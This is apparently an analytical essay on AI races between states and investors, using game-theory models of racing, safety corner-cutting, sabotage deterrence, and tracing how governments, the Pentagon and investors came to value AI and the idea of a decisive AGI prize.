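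The result changes if speed makes the disaster more likely. Suppose each unit either state spends adds k units of expected loss to both. An extra unit then costs a state 1 + k instead of 1, and each spends V/(4(1 + k)). At k = 1 the official's 7.75 falls to just under 3.9, and it falls below 3.15 once k exceeds about 1.5. A government has a reason to slow down if it thinks its own haste raises the danger to itself, but much less reason if it thinks its rival will cause the disaster anyway.

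### When only one state is convinced

The states may disagree about p. Suppose one puts it at 0.25, so its gap is 31, and the other puts it at 0.05, so its gap is 12.6. Each spends in proportion to its own gap, and their total spending is the product of the gaps divided by their sum, 31 × 12.6/43.6, or about 9.0.

| Which states are convinced | First state spends | Second state spends | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
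| Neither | 3.15 | 3.15 | 6.3 |
| First only | 6.4 | 2.6 | 9.0 |
| Both | 7.75 | 7.75 | 15.5 |

In this model, an all-out race requires both states to believe that AGI is a decisive strategic prize. Convincing one state adds 2.7 to total spending, and convincing the other adds a further 6.5. When only one is convinced, the other spends slightly less than before, because each unit it spends against a bigger spender adds less to its chance of winning, and it doesn't think the prize is worth much more effort. The convinced state also spends less than it would against an equally determined rival.

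In practice, if only one state believes AGI is a decisive prize, that may not last long. The model holds beliefs fixed, but a real government that saw its rival triple its spending on AGI would wonder what the rival knew. *Against racing to AGI* argues more generally that a state that races can persuade its opponents that they must race too, and so cause the race it feared.

Besides changing beliefs, the contest leaves out treaties, budget limits, private companies, third countries and the possibility that one side attacks the other. Both states start level and choose their spending once, at the same time. The model also counts only the spending meant to get ahead. The minister's hospital software would be worth buying even if no other country existed, so a government with the general-purpose view might spend more on AI in total than one preparing for a decisive race. But it has less reason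 to spend beyond the point where the AI pays for itself.

### What racing does to precautions

States can also speed up by taking fewer precautions, which worries most people who study AI races. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a Future of Humanity Institute report, models this choice. Each team has some ability to build AI and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety builds the AI first, and its safety level is the probability that the AI doesn't cause a disaster.

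"Racing to the Precipice" models an AI race in which a successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If a rival builds a successful AI, the team gets 1 − e, where e measures enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity therefore equals the gap in value between winning and losing to a successful rival, and believing that AGI is a decisive prize moves it towards 1.

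If no team knows its own ability or any other team's, the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), where e is the teams' enmity, n is the number of teams and µ measures how much ability matters compared with cutting corners. The risk is zero when µ is at least en. With two teams and µ = 1, the risk is 50% at an enmity of 1, 33% at 0.75 and zero at 0.5 or below. So in this model, rivals who merely prefer to win can behave quite safely, but two who regard defeat as a disaster can have a 50% chance of causing one.

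The risk rises when teams have more information. With two teams, µ = 1 and maximum enmity, the formulas give a risk of 50% when neither team knows its own ability and 67% when each does. Also learning the rival's ability leaves the risk at 67% in this case, but raises it further where ability counts for more.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of this structure but let the weaker state win sometimes. They added a parameter called decisiveness, which measures how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. A race can be decisive in this sense without a decisive prize. For example, a race for a modest export contract is highly decisive if the better bid always wins. Enmity still represents the size of the prize, and in their model more enmity generally means less safety.

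Their formulas for an extremely decisive race show how differently the same two states would act with different beliefs. Suppose each state knows the other's ability and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If enmity is 0.9, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.33 and the laggard chooses 0.03, which is almost no precautions. If enmity is 0.2, the leader takes every precaution and the laggard chooses 0.8. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) reaches a similar result in a different model. A laggard that is only moderately hostile, or far behind, won't use a risky technology until it has caught up, but a capable and very hostile one takes the risk before then.

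Emery-Xu and colleagues found that telling states about each other's progress makes a race riskier only when decisiveness is high. Otherwise, states that learn they are far ahead or behind have less reason to cut corners, and this reduces risk more than the panic of learning that a race is close increases it. Secrecy can also backfire, and their best example is the missile race of the 1950s. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets would have hundreds within two years. The United States responded by building missiles quickly, and by 1961, when it learned that the estimate was wrong, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

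Another of their examples, the atomic bomb, is less clear. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the British and American governments were much more confident that a bomb would work, spent heavily and took more risks. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the change to higher decisiveness. But by then the United States was also at war with Germany, which would have raised enmity, so the example can't separate the effect of decisiveness from that of enmity.

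### When restraint is stable

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by RAND, describes a simpler game in which each country chooses between a normal programme and an accelerated one. The country that reaches AGI first gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If either country accelerates, both payoffs fall by c because of the extra danger. (This c is an amount, unlike the probability c in the contest above.) If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of being first, and if only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is less than half.

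Accelerating against a cautious rival therefore raises a country's expected payoff by (0.5 − x)(A − B), before subtracting c. If that gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, where each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual caution. If the gain is smaller, the game is a coordination game, where mutual caution and mutual acceleration are both stable and each country wants to do what it expects the other to do.

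The invented gaps from the contest show how belief can move countries from one game to the other even when the technology and the danger stay the same. Suppose x is 0.3 and the shared cost is 5. If officials give the decisive prize a 5% chance, the gap is 12.6 and accelerating gains 2.5, less than the shared cost, so caution can last. If they give it a 25% chance, the gap is 31 and accelerating gains 6.2, more than the shared cost, so caution breaks down.

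As in the contest, once one country accelerates, both face the full shared danger, so the other can accelerate without making anything worse for itself. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two reckless programmes might be more dangerous than one, and that this would change the game. The second country would then have some reason to hold back.

They also studied a version in which AGI might arrive in any round, and countries earn ordinary returns from their AI programmes until it does. Caution is then easier to sustain if AGI is likely to take longer. Suppose the temptation to accelerate is worth 15 after subtracting the shared cost, and countries must pick a speed and stick to it. If AGI has a 50% chance of arriving in each round, caution lasts only if it earns at least 15 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 10%, an advantage of about 1.7 is enough. The minister's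 hospitals and factories could supply that advantage if a cautious programme left more money and engineers for them. A government that expects AGI within a year or two will give those returns much less weight.

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same beliefs about the benefits and risks, so their model doesn't cover the case where only one government is convinced. They list this assumption among the model's limitations. They also combine the payoffs from inventing AGI and from spreading it through the economy into a single number. A country that was slow to invent but quick to adopt might have a high B, which would shrink the gap and make caution easier.

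*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) represents the difference between the two beliefs with W, the size of the winner's advantage. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − W. A country that races accepts a safety level of 0.85, compared with 1 under a moratorium. If the safety level is the chance of avoiding a disaster, and a disaster is worth 0, then racing to a certain victory is worth 0.85. When W is 0.1, losing safely is worth 0.9, so even a country certain to lose does better that way than by racing to a certain victory. When W is 0.9, losing safely is worth only 0.1, so a country has a strong reason to accept the 15% risk of disaster.

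### Does belief in the prize defeat itself?

The models so far suggest that belief in a decisive prize makes races more likely and more dangerous. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept this belief for the sake of argument and conclude that states should not race. They take the case for racing to assume that superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. They argue that these same assumptions make racing extremely dangerous, even for the likely winner.

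If superintelligence could disable a rival's nuclear deterrent, the rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack before the system was finished. If the system could overpower every army, losing control of it would be catastrophic for its owner too. Katzke and Futerman add that loss of control would be more likely, since a decisive lead requires very rapid progress, which leaves little time to develop methods of control. If the owner did keep control, the few people in charge would have the same overwhelming advantage over their own parliament and courts as over foreign armies.

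They conclude that the race is what they call a trust dilemma, which has the same structure as RAND's coordination game, rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each state therefore prefers to hold back if the other does. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will, so an agreement could survive imperfect inspections.

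The case for holding back depends almost entirely on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. If that payoff were 8, a state would need to be more than a third confident that its rival was holding back before it did the same. Above 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again, and no amount of confidence would justify holding back. The 2 reflects a judgement that winning alone is almost as bad as a race that everyone loses. A government could accept that superintelligence brings a decisive advantage and still reject this judgement, because it trusts its engineers to control the system, its generals to deter an attack and itself to use the power well. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is.

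Katzke and Futerman give an example of how a state concerned only with its own survival might risk everyone else's. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If American officials consider Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, they will build it, because 10% is less than 20%. Katzke and Futerman propose verification as the solution. Large data centres are easy to see from outside, so they think each side could check on the other with a tolerable burden. They concede that this would be harder if developers learned to train such systems across many small sites or with far less computing power.

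In the contest, a stronger belief in a decisive prize makes a treaty more valuable to both sides but also more fragile, because it raises the reward for cheating by the same proportion. Two states that agree to spend nothing each save V/4, which is 3.15 at the lower credence and 7.75 at the higher one. But a state that secretly spends a small amount while its rival spends nothing wins almost for certain and gains V/2, which rises from 6.3 to 15.5. The Manhattan Trap argument works for a government that believes in the dangers of winning as firmly as in the prize, and warnings about AGI don't always convey both equally well.

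### Sabotage

A state that is losing a race can spend more, take fewer precautions, or try to stop the leader. Suppose it has a 20% chance of winning and could restore that to 50% by wrecking the leader's largest data centre. The attack is worth 30% of the gap between winning and losing, which is 2.4 if AI is a general-purpose technology and the gap is 8, or 30 if AGI is a decisive prize and the gap is 100. If the expected harm to the attacker, including retaliation, is between 2.4 and 30, the attack makes sense only to a government that believes in the decisive prize.

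The two beliefs also imply different targets and timing for an attack. A gradual lead is spread across thousands of firms, colleges and army units, so bombing one building wouldn't remove it. A decisive lead might depend on one project in a few known places, and the laggard would have to attack before the project succeeded, because it might be unable to afterwards. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which players who fell behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict. If spies can steal the trained model, the leader may lose its advantage, but if they can't, the laggard has more reason to attack.

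Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states should use this motive to deter each other. They called the result mutually assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the cold war doctrine of mutually assured destruction. As *Against racing to AGI* summarises it, a state that tried to build superintelligence could expect its rivals to derail the project, with covert sabotage or cyberattacks if possible and strikes on data centres as a last resort. If every major power knew this, none would start such a project or have to race.

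The paper that summarises the proposal also raises doubts about parts of it. Algorithms and chips can improve without a few huge data centres, so over time a state could build the same system with equipment that is harder to find and hit, and sabotage would only delay it. Well-defended projects might also use their own AI to repair software flaws faster than attackers could exploit them. If cyberattacks stopped working, missiles might be the only threat left, and they carry a risk of escalation that the proposal tries to avoid.

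MAIM also runs into difficulty if the leading powers don't share the decisive-prize view. A government that sees AI as a general-purpose technology wouldn't threaten war over a data centre. If it were building a large one for ordinary business, it might not realise that a rival saw the data centre as a mortal threat, and so might not take the rival's threats seriously. Deterrence of this sort works best when both sides believe in the prize, which is also when they would race hardest without deterrence.

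### Is a gradual advantage reason enough to race?

One objection is that states have plenty of reason to compete even without a decisive prize, if they expect AI to give their rivals somewhat larger economies, better drones and better intelligence every year. On this view, dropping the idea of a decisive prize doesn't weaken the case for racing and may even strengthen it, because a gradual advantage is much easier to believe in, and many officials and investors already believe in it.

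The general-purpose view also produces real competition in the contest, since each state still spends 2 to get ahead when p is zero. The value of 8 for a gradual lead might also be far too low. If officials thought a gradual lead was worth 31, they would spend 7.75 even if they gave a decisive prize no chance, exactly as much as the official who gives it a 25% chance. Sytsma's flywheel, in which a lead in adoption keeps widening, is probably the best argument for a value that large. The two beliefs differ over how much a leader gains over a follower, so a large enough gradual lead would create the same incentive to race as a possible decisive prize.

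Smaller gaps change how states compete, though. In the example from Armstrong and colleagues, two teams take no risks unless enmity is above 0.5, so a state could have good reason to compete and no reason to skimp on safety. If the minister runs a two-month safety test, she loses about two months of benefits, which she can weigh against the accident the test might prevent. The adviser thinks the same two months might decide the contest.

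A state can also seek a gradual advantage without trying to reach AGI first. In late 2024, Katzke and Futerman thought the dominant aim in American politics was still to keep a general technological lead over China, and they argued that this aim didn't require a race to superintelligence.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) responds to the form of the objection that governments use most, that they should drop safety rules to stay ahead. He argues that leads don't last long enough to justify this. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so a country that gives up its safeguards loses them permanently in exchange for an advantage that disappears within about a year. Those figures predate the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic, which could make leads last longer if rivals don't match it. Abiri's argument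 is strongest against people who want speed for a gradual advantage. People who expect a decisive prize would reply that even a short lead is enough if they hold it when the prize is won.

### Investors

Investors face a similar choice, although they can buy shares in several competitors at once. An investor with the general-purpose view sees many companies that could profit as AI spreads, such as chip makers, electricity companies, software firms, or a chain of clinics that learns to run its offices with half the staff. She doesn't know which will, and she suspects that competition will push down the price of AI models, as it does with most things that several firms can make. So she spreads her money across suppliers and adopters, and sells shares when their price rises too far above what she thinks future profits could justify. An investor who had bought only generator makers would have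 missed much of the gain from electrifying factories.

The decisive-prize view can justify much higher valuations. Suppose winning the race to AGI would be worth $50 trillion and a company has a one-in-ten chance of winning. The company is then worth $5 trillion, before any discount for delay or risk, even if it has no revenue. An investor who thinks this scenario has only a 25% chance of being true could still justify paying $1.25 trillion. This year's losses hardly affect that figure, and there is little reason to own the company in fifth place.

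Money on those terms also lets the companies race harder. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models AI laboratories that compete for a prize while creating a danger they all share. Raising the prize share to 0.75 makes the laboratories race as hard as the model allows. The shared danger does little to deter the investor, because if she expects AI to cause a catastrophe whether or not she owns the shares, selling them won't protect her. A small investor's choice almost never affects the risk, but a fund's may if it is large enough to decide whether a laboratory can afford its next data centre.

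The adviser assumes that the first state with AGI will gain a decisive lead, but the investor must also assume that a company will hold that lead and that its profits will reach shareholders. A government that believed a private firm was about to gain power over every other state would probably not let it operate as an ordinary business. It might nationalise the firm, cap its profits or forbid it to sell its best model.

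## How governments and investors came to value AI as a tool

The industry minister could have decided that AI was worth hundreds of budget lines without anyone mentioning AGI to her. She might have watched AI do something that used to take a skilled person, heard that a firm had used it to cut costs, learned that a rival government had a plan for it, or seen an AI weapon work in another country's war. Investors and generals have reached similar conclusions in the same ways.

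### A machine wins at Go

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London subsidiary DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one in Seoul. Go has far too many possible positions for a computer to search them all, and many experts had expected a win like this to take another decade. Even viewers who didn't know this could see that a machine had beaten a Korean champion in his home country.

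Two days after the AlphaGo match, the South Korean government announced that it would invest 1 trillion won ($863 million) in AI, according to *Assessing South Korea's AI Ecosystem*, a report by CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University. President Park Geun-hye credited the "AlphaGo shock" with persuading the country of AI's importance "before it is too late". A programme of that size takes more than two days to design, so officials had probably prepared much of it already, and the match gave them a reason to announce it.

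AlphaGo could only play Go, a game with fixed rules and a clear winner. The Korean government concluded from the match that computers could now learn skills people had thought needed intuition, and that Korean industry should learn to use such systems. A country can act on those conclusions without believing that anyone will ever build AGI.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up in 2018 to advise on AI, complained in its *Draft Final Report* (2021) that the computer's victory in the same Go match had shocked other nations into action but not the United States.

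### Savings that a manager can count

In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that a customer-service assistant built on OpenAI's models had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month. The assistant handled two thirds of the company's customer-service chats, about the work of 700 full-time agents, and Klarna expected it to add $40 million to that year's profit. A manager elsewhere who knew what her own call centre cost didn't need a view about machine intelligence to try a similar assistant, and she could cancel the subscription if it disappointed her.

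The results partly disappointed Klarna, whose chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said in 2025 that focusing on cost had lowered the quality of service. The company began recruiting people again. Commercial results correct mistaken impressions of AI's value in a way that a televised match doesn't, because a firm that pays for a tool usually finds out within a year or two whether it was worth the money.

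The consultancy McKinsey, which sells advice on adopting AI, surveyed nearly 2,000 people at companies around the world for *The state of AI in 2025*. In the survey, 88% said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one part of the business, up from 78% a year earlier. A company could count towards that figure even if only one marketing team used a chatbot. Only about a third said their organisations had begun to scale AI up across the company, and 39% reported any effect on operating profit. Many firms seem to have bought AI before seeing whether it raised their profits, partly because they had heard that it had done so elsewhere.

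### China's plan, as Washington read it

In July 2017 China's State Council published its *New Generation AI Development Plan*, which aimed to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Much of the plan concerned industry. It set output targets, including a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan by 2030 and related industries worth ten times as much.

American officials and contractors saw it as a challenge. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* says American fears of losing an AI race to China began that year. The consultancy and defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS paid for an article in *The Atlantic* that described a technological contest at least as consequential as the space race. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that if it restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, American companies would fall behind Chinese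 ones. The next year the defence secretary, Mark Esper, asked technology companies to work with the armed forces on AI, citing China's ambitions.

The Commission drew a similar conclusion. Its draft describes China as "organized, resourced, and determined to win the technology competition" and says it has a head start in carrying out a national plan. The commissioners wanted the US government to take a much larger part in funding and directing AI so that the United States would stay ahead.

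A rival's plan is weaker evidence about a technology than a match or a set of accounts, because it shows what the rival hopes to do but gives little evidence of whether AI will be useful or whether the rival will meet its targets. But it is an effective argument in a budget meeting, because nobody there has to judge the technology. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer.

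Even the size of China's AI effort was hard to establish. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, a company that prepares data for AI systems, warned a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. Fox News cited reports that China spent about $1.6 billion on military AI, slightly less than the Pentagon requested for AI in its 2024 budget. Wang's claim covered AI in general, so the two figures may not be comparable.

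China's plan also can't explain the Pentagon's initial interest in AI, because the Pentagon launched Project Maven in April 2017, three months before the plan appeared. The project was meant to process drone video and reduce the workload of intelligence analysts (Aviation Today, 2020).

### Drones and the Pentagon's budget

Military use persuades people much as profit does, because an army can see a weapon work before buying it. In 2020 Azerbaijan fought Armenia with Turkish drones and Israeli loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target. The Commission took this as confirmation that autonomous weapons were spreading.

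In April 2026, after the war with Iran, the Pentagon asked Congress for a much larger sum of $53.6 billion for "autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics" in fiscal year 2027, which begins in October 2026. Jules Hurst, the acting comptroller, said that drone warfare was "rapidly reshaping the modern battlefield" (DefenseScoop, 2026). The headline of Associated Press' *US military pushes for boost in 2027 spending on drones* (2026) links the request to weapons that American forces used in that war. Including defences against drones, the total came to about $75 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). The budget of one small office for autonomous warfare would rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion.

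Congress may grant far less than this request. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that most of the office's money depended on Congress passing a reconciliation bill, a budget bill that the Senate can pass with a simple majority. The Congressional Research Service (2026) lists drones and AI among the priorities for which the Pentagon requested money outside the usual annual bills.

Earlier requests were far smaller. Transformer reports that the Pentagon's AI request more than doubled in three years, from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and describes this as part of the reaction to China. The Department of Defense's budget documents confirm both figures. *DOD Releases Fiscal Year 2021 Budget Proposal* (2020) gives $841 million, and *Defense Budget Overview* (2023) gives $1.8 billion for fiscal 2024. AI's share of the Pentagon's total request rose from about 0.12% to 0.21%.

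| Fiscal year | Pentagon request | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $841 million | AI, with a further $1.7 billion for autonomy |
| 2022 | $874 million | AI |
| 2023 | No AI figure | |
| 2024 | $1.8 billion | AI, including staff training and data management across the department |
| 2025 | $1.8 billion | AI, with the same description as 2024 |
| 2026 | $13.4 billion | Autonomous and remotely operated systems |
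| 2027 | $53.6 billion | Autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics |

The growth is hard to interpret from the two endpoints alone. The Department of Defense's *FY2021 Budget Request* (2020) describes the AI money as continuing two "pathfinders", Project Maven and the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, while the 2024 figure also covers staff training and data cleanup across the department. Some of the increase may therefore be existing work newly counted as AI. According to Fox News, the request hardly changed in 2022 and the 2023 budget gave no figure for AI, so the whole increase appears in the 2024 request, published in March 2023. By then the Commission had reported and ChatGPT had been out for four months, and which of these mattered can't be determined from the totals.

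A 2023 law capping defence spending kept the Pentagon's 2025 request for AI funding from growing, officials explained in DefenseScoop's *Why the Pentagon didn't request higher funding for AI in fiscal 2025* (2024). They couldn't immediately list everything the $1.8 billion request covered.

A military's AI budget line can shrink while its use of AI grows. Defense Daily reports that the Pentagon asked for $250 million for Project Maven in fiscal 2021 and expected to need only $120 million by 2023, presumably because the army, navy and air force would by then be running the software themselves and recording the costs under intelligence or aircraft. C4ISRNET (2023) cites a count of at least 685 AI projects across the department in 2021, several of them tied to major weapons. That looks much more like spending on a general-purpose technology than the pursuit of a decisive strategic prize.

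The jump in 2026 has a similar problem. An official said in DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech* that this was the first year in which the Pentagon gave autonomy its own section. Sherman (2025), in *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*, found the $13.4 billion scattered through documents that mention either autonomous or remotely operated systems. A drone that a soldier steers by hand can count toward that total, so adding the last two rows of the table to the AI figures above them would be misleading.

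One item in the 2027 request might reflect the adviser's view. MeriTalk reports $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control, including $46 billion for a multi-year "sovereign AI arsenal". The phrase could mean computers that run targeting software for every army unit, or computers for building AI that nobody else has.

### Who was selling AI

Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armed forces, and Scale AI both advocated a bigger Pentagon AI budget to counter China. Over the same period, Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI won a deal worth $249 million. Booz Allen, which had an obvious interest in promoting AI, responded to the Commission's final report by saying that AI was no longer a "luxury good" but a necessity.

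But these advocates were mostly selling AI as a tool, and their case differs from the case for AGI even when both mention China. Wang told Congress that the winner would be the country able to "most rapidly and effectively integrate new technology into war-fighting". This is a claim about adoption, and Jeffrey Ding could agree with most of it. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for advanced AI, has a commercial reason to go further. It calls limits on chip exports misguided and says that America wins by sharing its technologies with the world. Sharing them would be reckless if the chips could give China a permanent lead, so Nvidia benefits if officials see AI as a general-purpose technology.

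The Commission is a harder case because it had money, official standing and a chairman, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, who kept arguing for its recommendations. Its final report of March 2021 recommended $40 billion for federal AI research, which it called a "modest down payment", and a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending. "To win in AI, we need more money, more talent, stronger leadership," Schmidt said in a discussion covered by VentureBeat. He and the other commissioners then tried to persuade the people who controlled the budgets.

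Their case rested on ordinary AI rather than AGI. The draft has sixteen chapters on subjects such as warfare, intelligence, talent, patents and microelectronics, and none of their titles mentions AGI. The introductory survey of research has one paragraph on AGI, which says that breakthroughs are "decades away and in no way guaranteed" and that the United States should study the subject anyway. The corresponding chapter of the final report, NSCAI's *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, kept the heading "Toward More General Artificial Intelligence" and, in that section, describes AI so far as narrow and deep compared with human abilities.

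Much of the draft is close to the minister's view. It warns that "trying to employ AI is a slog even after the science is settled", because organisations have to collect data, adapt old equipment and change how people work. In the draft, the winner is whoever first turns AI into applications.

NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* calls AI "not even comparable to a general-purpose technology like electricity". This seems to extend the minister's view rather than reject it. The next sentence borrows Thomas Edison's remark that electricity is a "field of fields", apparently to suggest that AI will reach even further than electricity did. The same passage denies that the AI race resembles the race to the moon, which had a finishing line. The commissioners expected AI to be a tool with enormous effects that many countries would use, and they wanted America to use it first.

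Some people around the Commission had thought a good deal about AGI. Jason Matheny, a member, had researched existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and later worked in the White House on the 2022 chip controls. The Commission's silence about AGI therefore suggests that, in 2021, a group seeking tens of billions of dollars didn't need that argument and perhaps thought it would do more harm than good.

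Officials came to see AI as a general-purpose technology without accepting anyone's argument about AGI, but some of what impressed them came from people who believed in it. The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI wanted to build general intelligence, and both companies took money from investors who shared that hope. OpenAI's models ran Klarna's assistant. Without these believers, officials would still have had Google Translate, fraud detection and software that reads X-rays, because many researchers with no interest in AGI were making rapid progress in the early 2010s. But they might have had to wait several more years for a chatbot that could answer a customer's letter.

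### What ordinary returns can pay for

Most of the spending on AI so far can be justified without a broad theory of what AI will become. A chatbot subscription can pay for itself within a year, and a drone is worth buying if it destroys a tank that costs a hundred times as much. Data centres are different, because the companies that build them are betting on customers who may not exist yet.

A company that spends $100 billion on data centres that last six years, and wants a return of 10% a year, has to clear about $23 billion a year after paying for electricity and staff. In January 2025 Microsoft said that it would spend about $80 billion on data centres for AI in the fiscal year ending that June, which on the same terms would have to clear about $18 billion a year. That month it also reported that its AI business was earning revenue at a rate of $13 billion a year, up 175% from a year earlier.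 Another year of such growth would take revenue to about $36 billion. Even if half of that went on running costs, the rest would roughly cover the required $18 billion, provided that the older data centres had already been paid for. A cautious investor might want better odds, but accepting these wouldn't require a belief in AGI.

Some of the revenue may have been Microsoft's own money coming back, because Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, one of its biggest customers for AI computing.

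By 2026 the sums had grown several times over. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* that the four companies' planned capital spending was 77% above the $410 billion they spent in 2025. On the same assumptions, the two years' spending together would have to earn about $260 billion a year. That overstates what AI has to earn, because the total includes Amazon's warehouses and computers for ordinary websites, and buildings outlast the chips in them. If only half of the spending is for AI, it would still have to earn $130 billion a year, far more than the AI revenue companies reported in 2025 could support.

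The 2026 spending therefore seems justified only if companies expected larger returns than they had seen when they planned it. People disagree about what they expect. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by Transformer, says that American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres "to create AGI". The companies can reply that demand exceeds their computing capacity, and that Google and Meta also use AI to choose advertisements, which brings in extra income that they don't report as AI income.

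Ordinary commercial expectations can support very large investments in AI. In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year, and that he expected its revenue to reach hundreds of billions by 2030. This is a forecast of sales, and it may be wrong. An investor could believe it and still expect four or five rivals to sell similar products.

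Zuckerberg gave a different reason for spending heavily on AI in September 2025. He said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that Meta ran a greater risk if superintelligence arrived in three years and the company had built on a five-year timeline. Present returns could not justify spending for that reason, so this part of the spending does depend on the prospect of something close to AGI. Yet he feared that Meta would be badly placed to make new products, which is much less severe than permanent subordination to the winner.

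The same chips can answer customers' questions during the day and train a new model overnight, so a data center doesn't show which belief led a company to build it. A company that expects both uses doesn't need to divide the cost between them, and its shareholders can't work out the split from the accounts.

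## How the idea of a decisive AGI prize reached Washington and investors

From 2017 onwards, people who wanted others to believe in a decisive AGI prize made their case to intelligence officials, White House staff, members of Congress and fund managers. Some of their arguments are on record, but many accounts of private meetings rest on unnamed sources, so it is often clearer who made the argument than whether it changed anyone's mind.

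Four groups argued that AGI would be a decisive prize. Safety-minded researchers, and the foundations that fund them, had discussed decisive advantages since at least Bostrom's 2014 book. AI companies wanted investment and favourable regulation. Defence contractors, former officials and politicians wanted a harder line on China, and investors wanted to know which shares would rise. The groups overlap considerably. Eric Schmidt, for instance, ran Google, chaired the National Security Commission on AI, invests in technology companies and funds policy research.

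*When the chips are down* (April 2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim, traces much of this history and argues that technology companies have used the idea of a race with China to win export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. Lu's article for Transformer, which Hashim edits, draws on the paper. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also funded several of the think tanks in this history. Transformer could therefore have a reason to go easy on safety funders, although the article does list the foundation's grants. Ó hÉigeartaigh also takes a side, calling the race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction".

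### A sales pitch in 2017

In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites. He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded the claim was just a sales pitch.

This is a second-hand account of a private conversation, and the official's view of Altman's motive is a judgement. There is no public evidence that China had such a project, and the plan it published that July was mostly about industry. There is also no public sign that the government paid. OpenAI's first billion-dollar investment came from Microsoft in 2019.

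Altman was speaking for an AI company, though safety-minded people had helped build it. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million the same year, hoping to make its work safer. Nobody has shown that the foundation was involved in the pitch.

### The October 2022 chip controls

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department stopped American companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. Washington first tried to control model weights, the files that make up a trained model, in January 2025. People still disagree about whether officials imposed the 2022 controls because of AGI or because of ordinary military uses.

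In its public explanation, the department said that China was using advanced chips to build weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to speed up military planning and to commit human-rights abuses. It did not mention AGI. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had spoken at an event held by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Schmidt founded. He said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough, and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. That aim is much broader than keeping chips out of particular missiles, but the industry minister might say the same about any technology that the whole economy depends on.

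The rule's technical details suggest concern about both nuclear weapons and large AI models. It restricted supplies for Chinese supercomputers, which it defined partly by their speed at double-precision arithmetic. Physicists need that precision to simulate nuclear explosions, but AI developers mostly don't. For individual chips, the department set limits using both a chip's own speed and the speed of its connections to other chips. Fast connections matter most for training one large model on thousands of chips at once, so the department clearly had large AI models in mind. It could have worried about their use in cyberattacks and battlefield planning without expecting AGI.

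The case that AGI mattered to the controls rests mainly on who worked on them. Transformer cites a WIRED report that traces the controls to people who overlapped at CSET, the Georgetown think tank, and the White House science office. They include Tarun Chhabra, Ben Buchanan and Jason Matheny, a former existential-risk researcher who served on Schmidt's commission. Open Philanthropy helped fund CSET.

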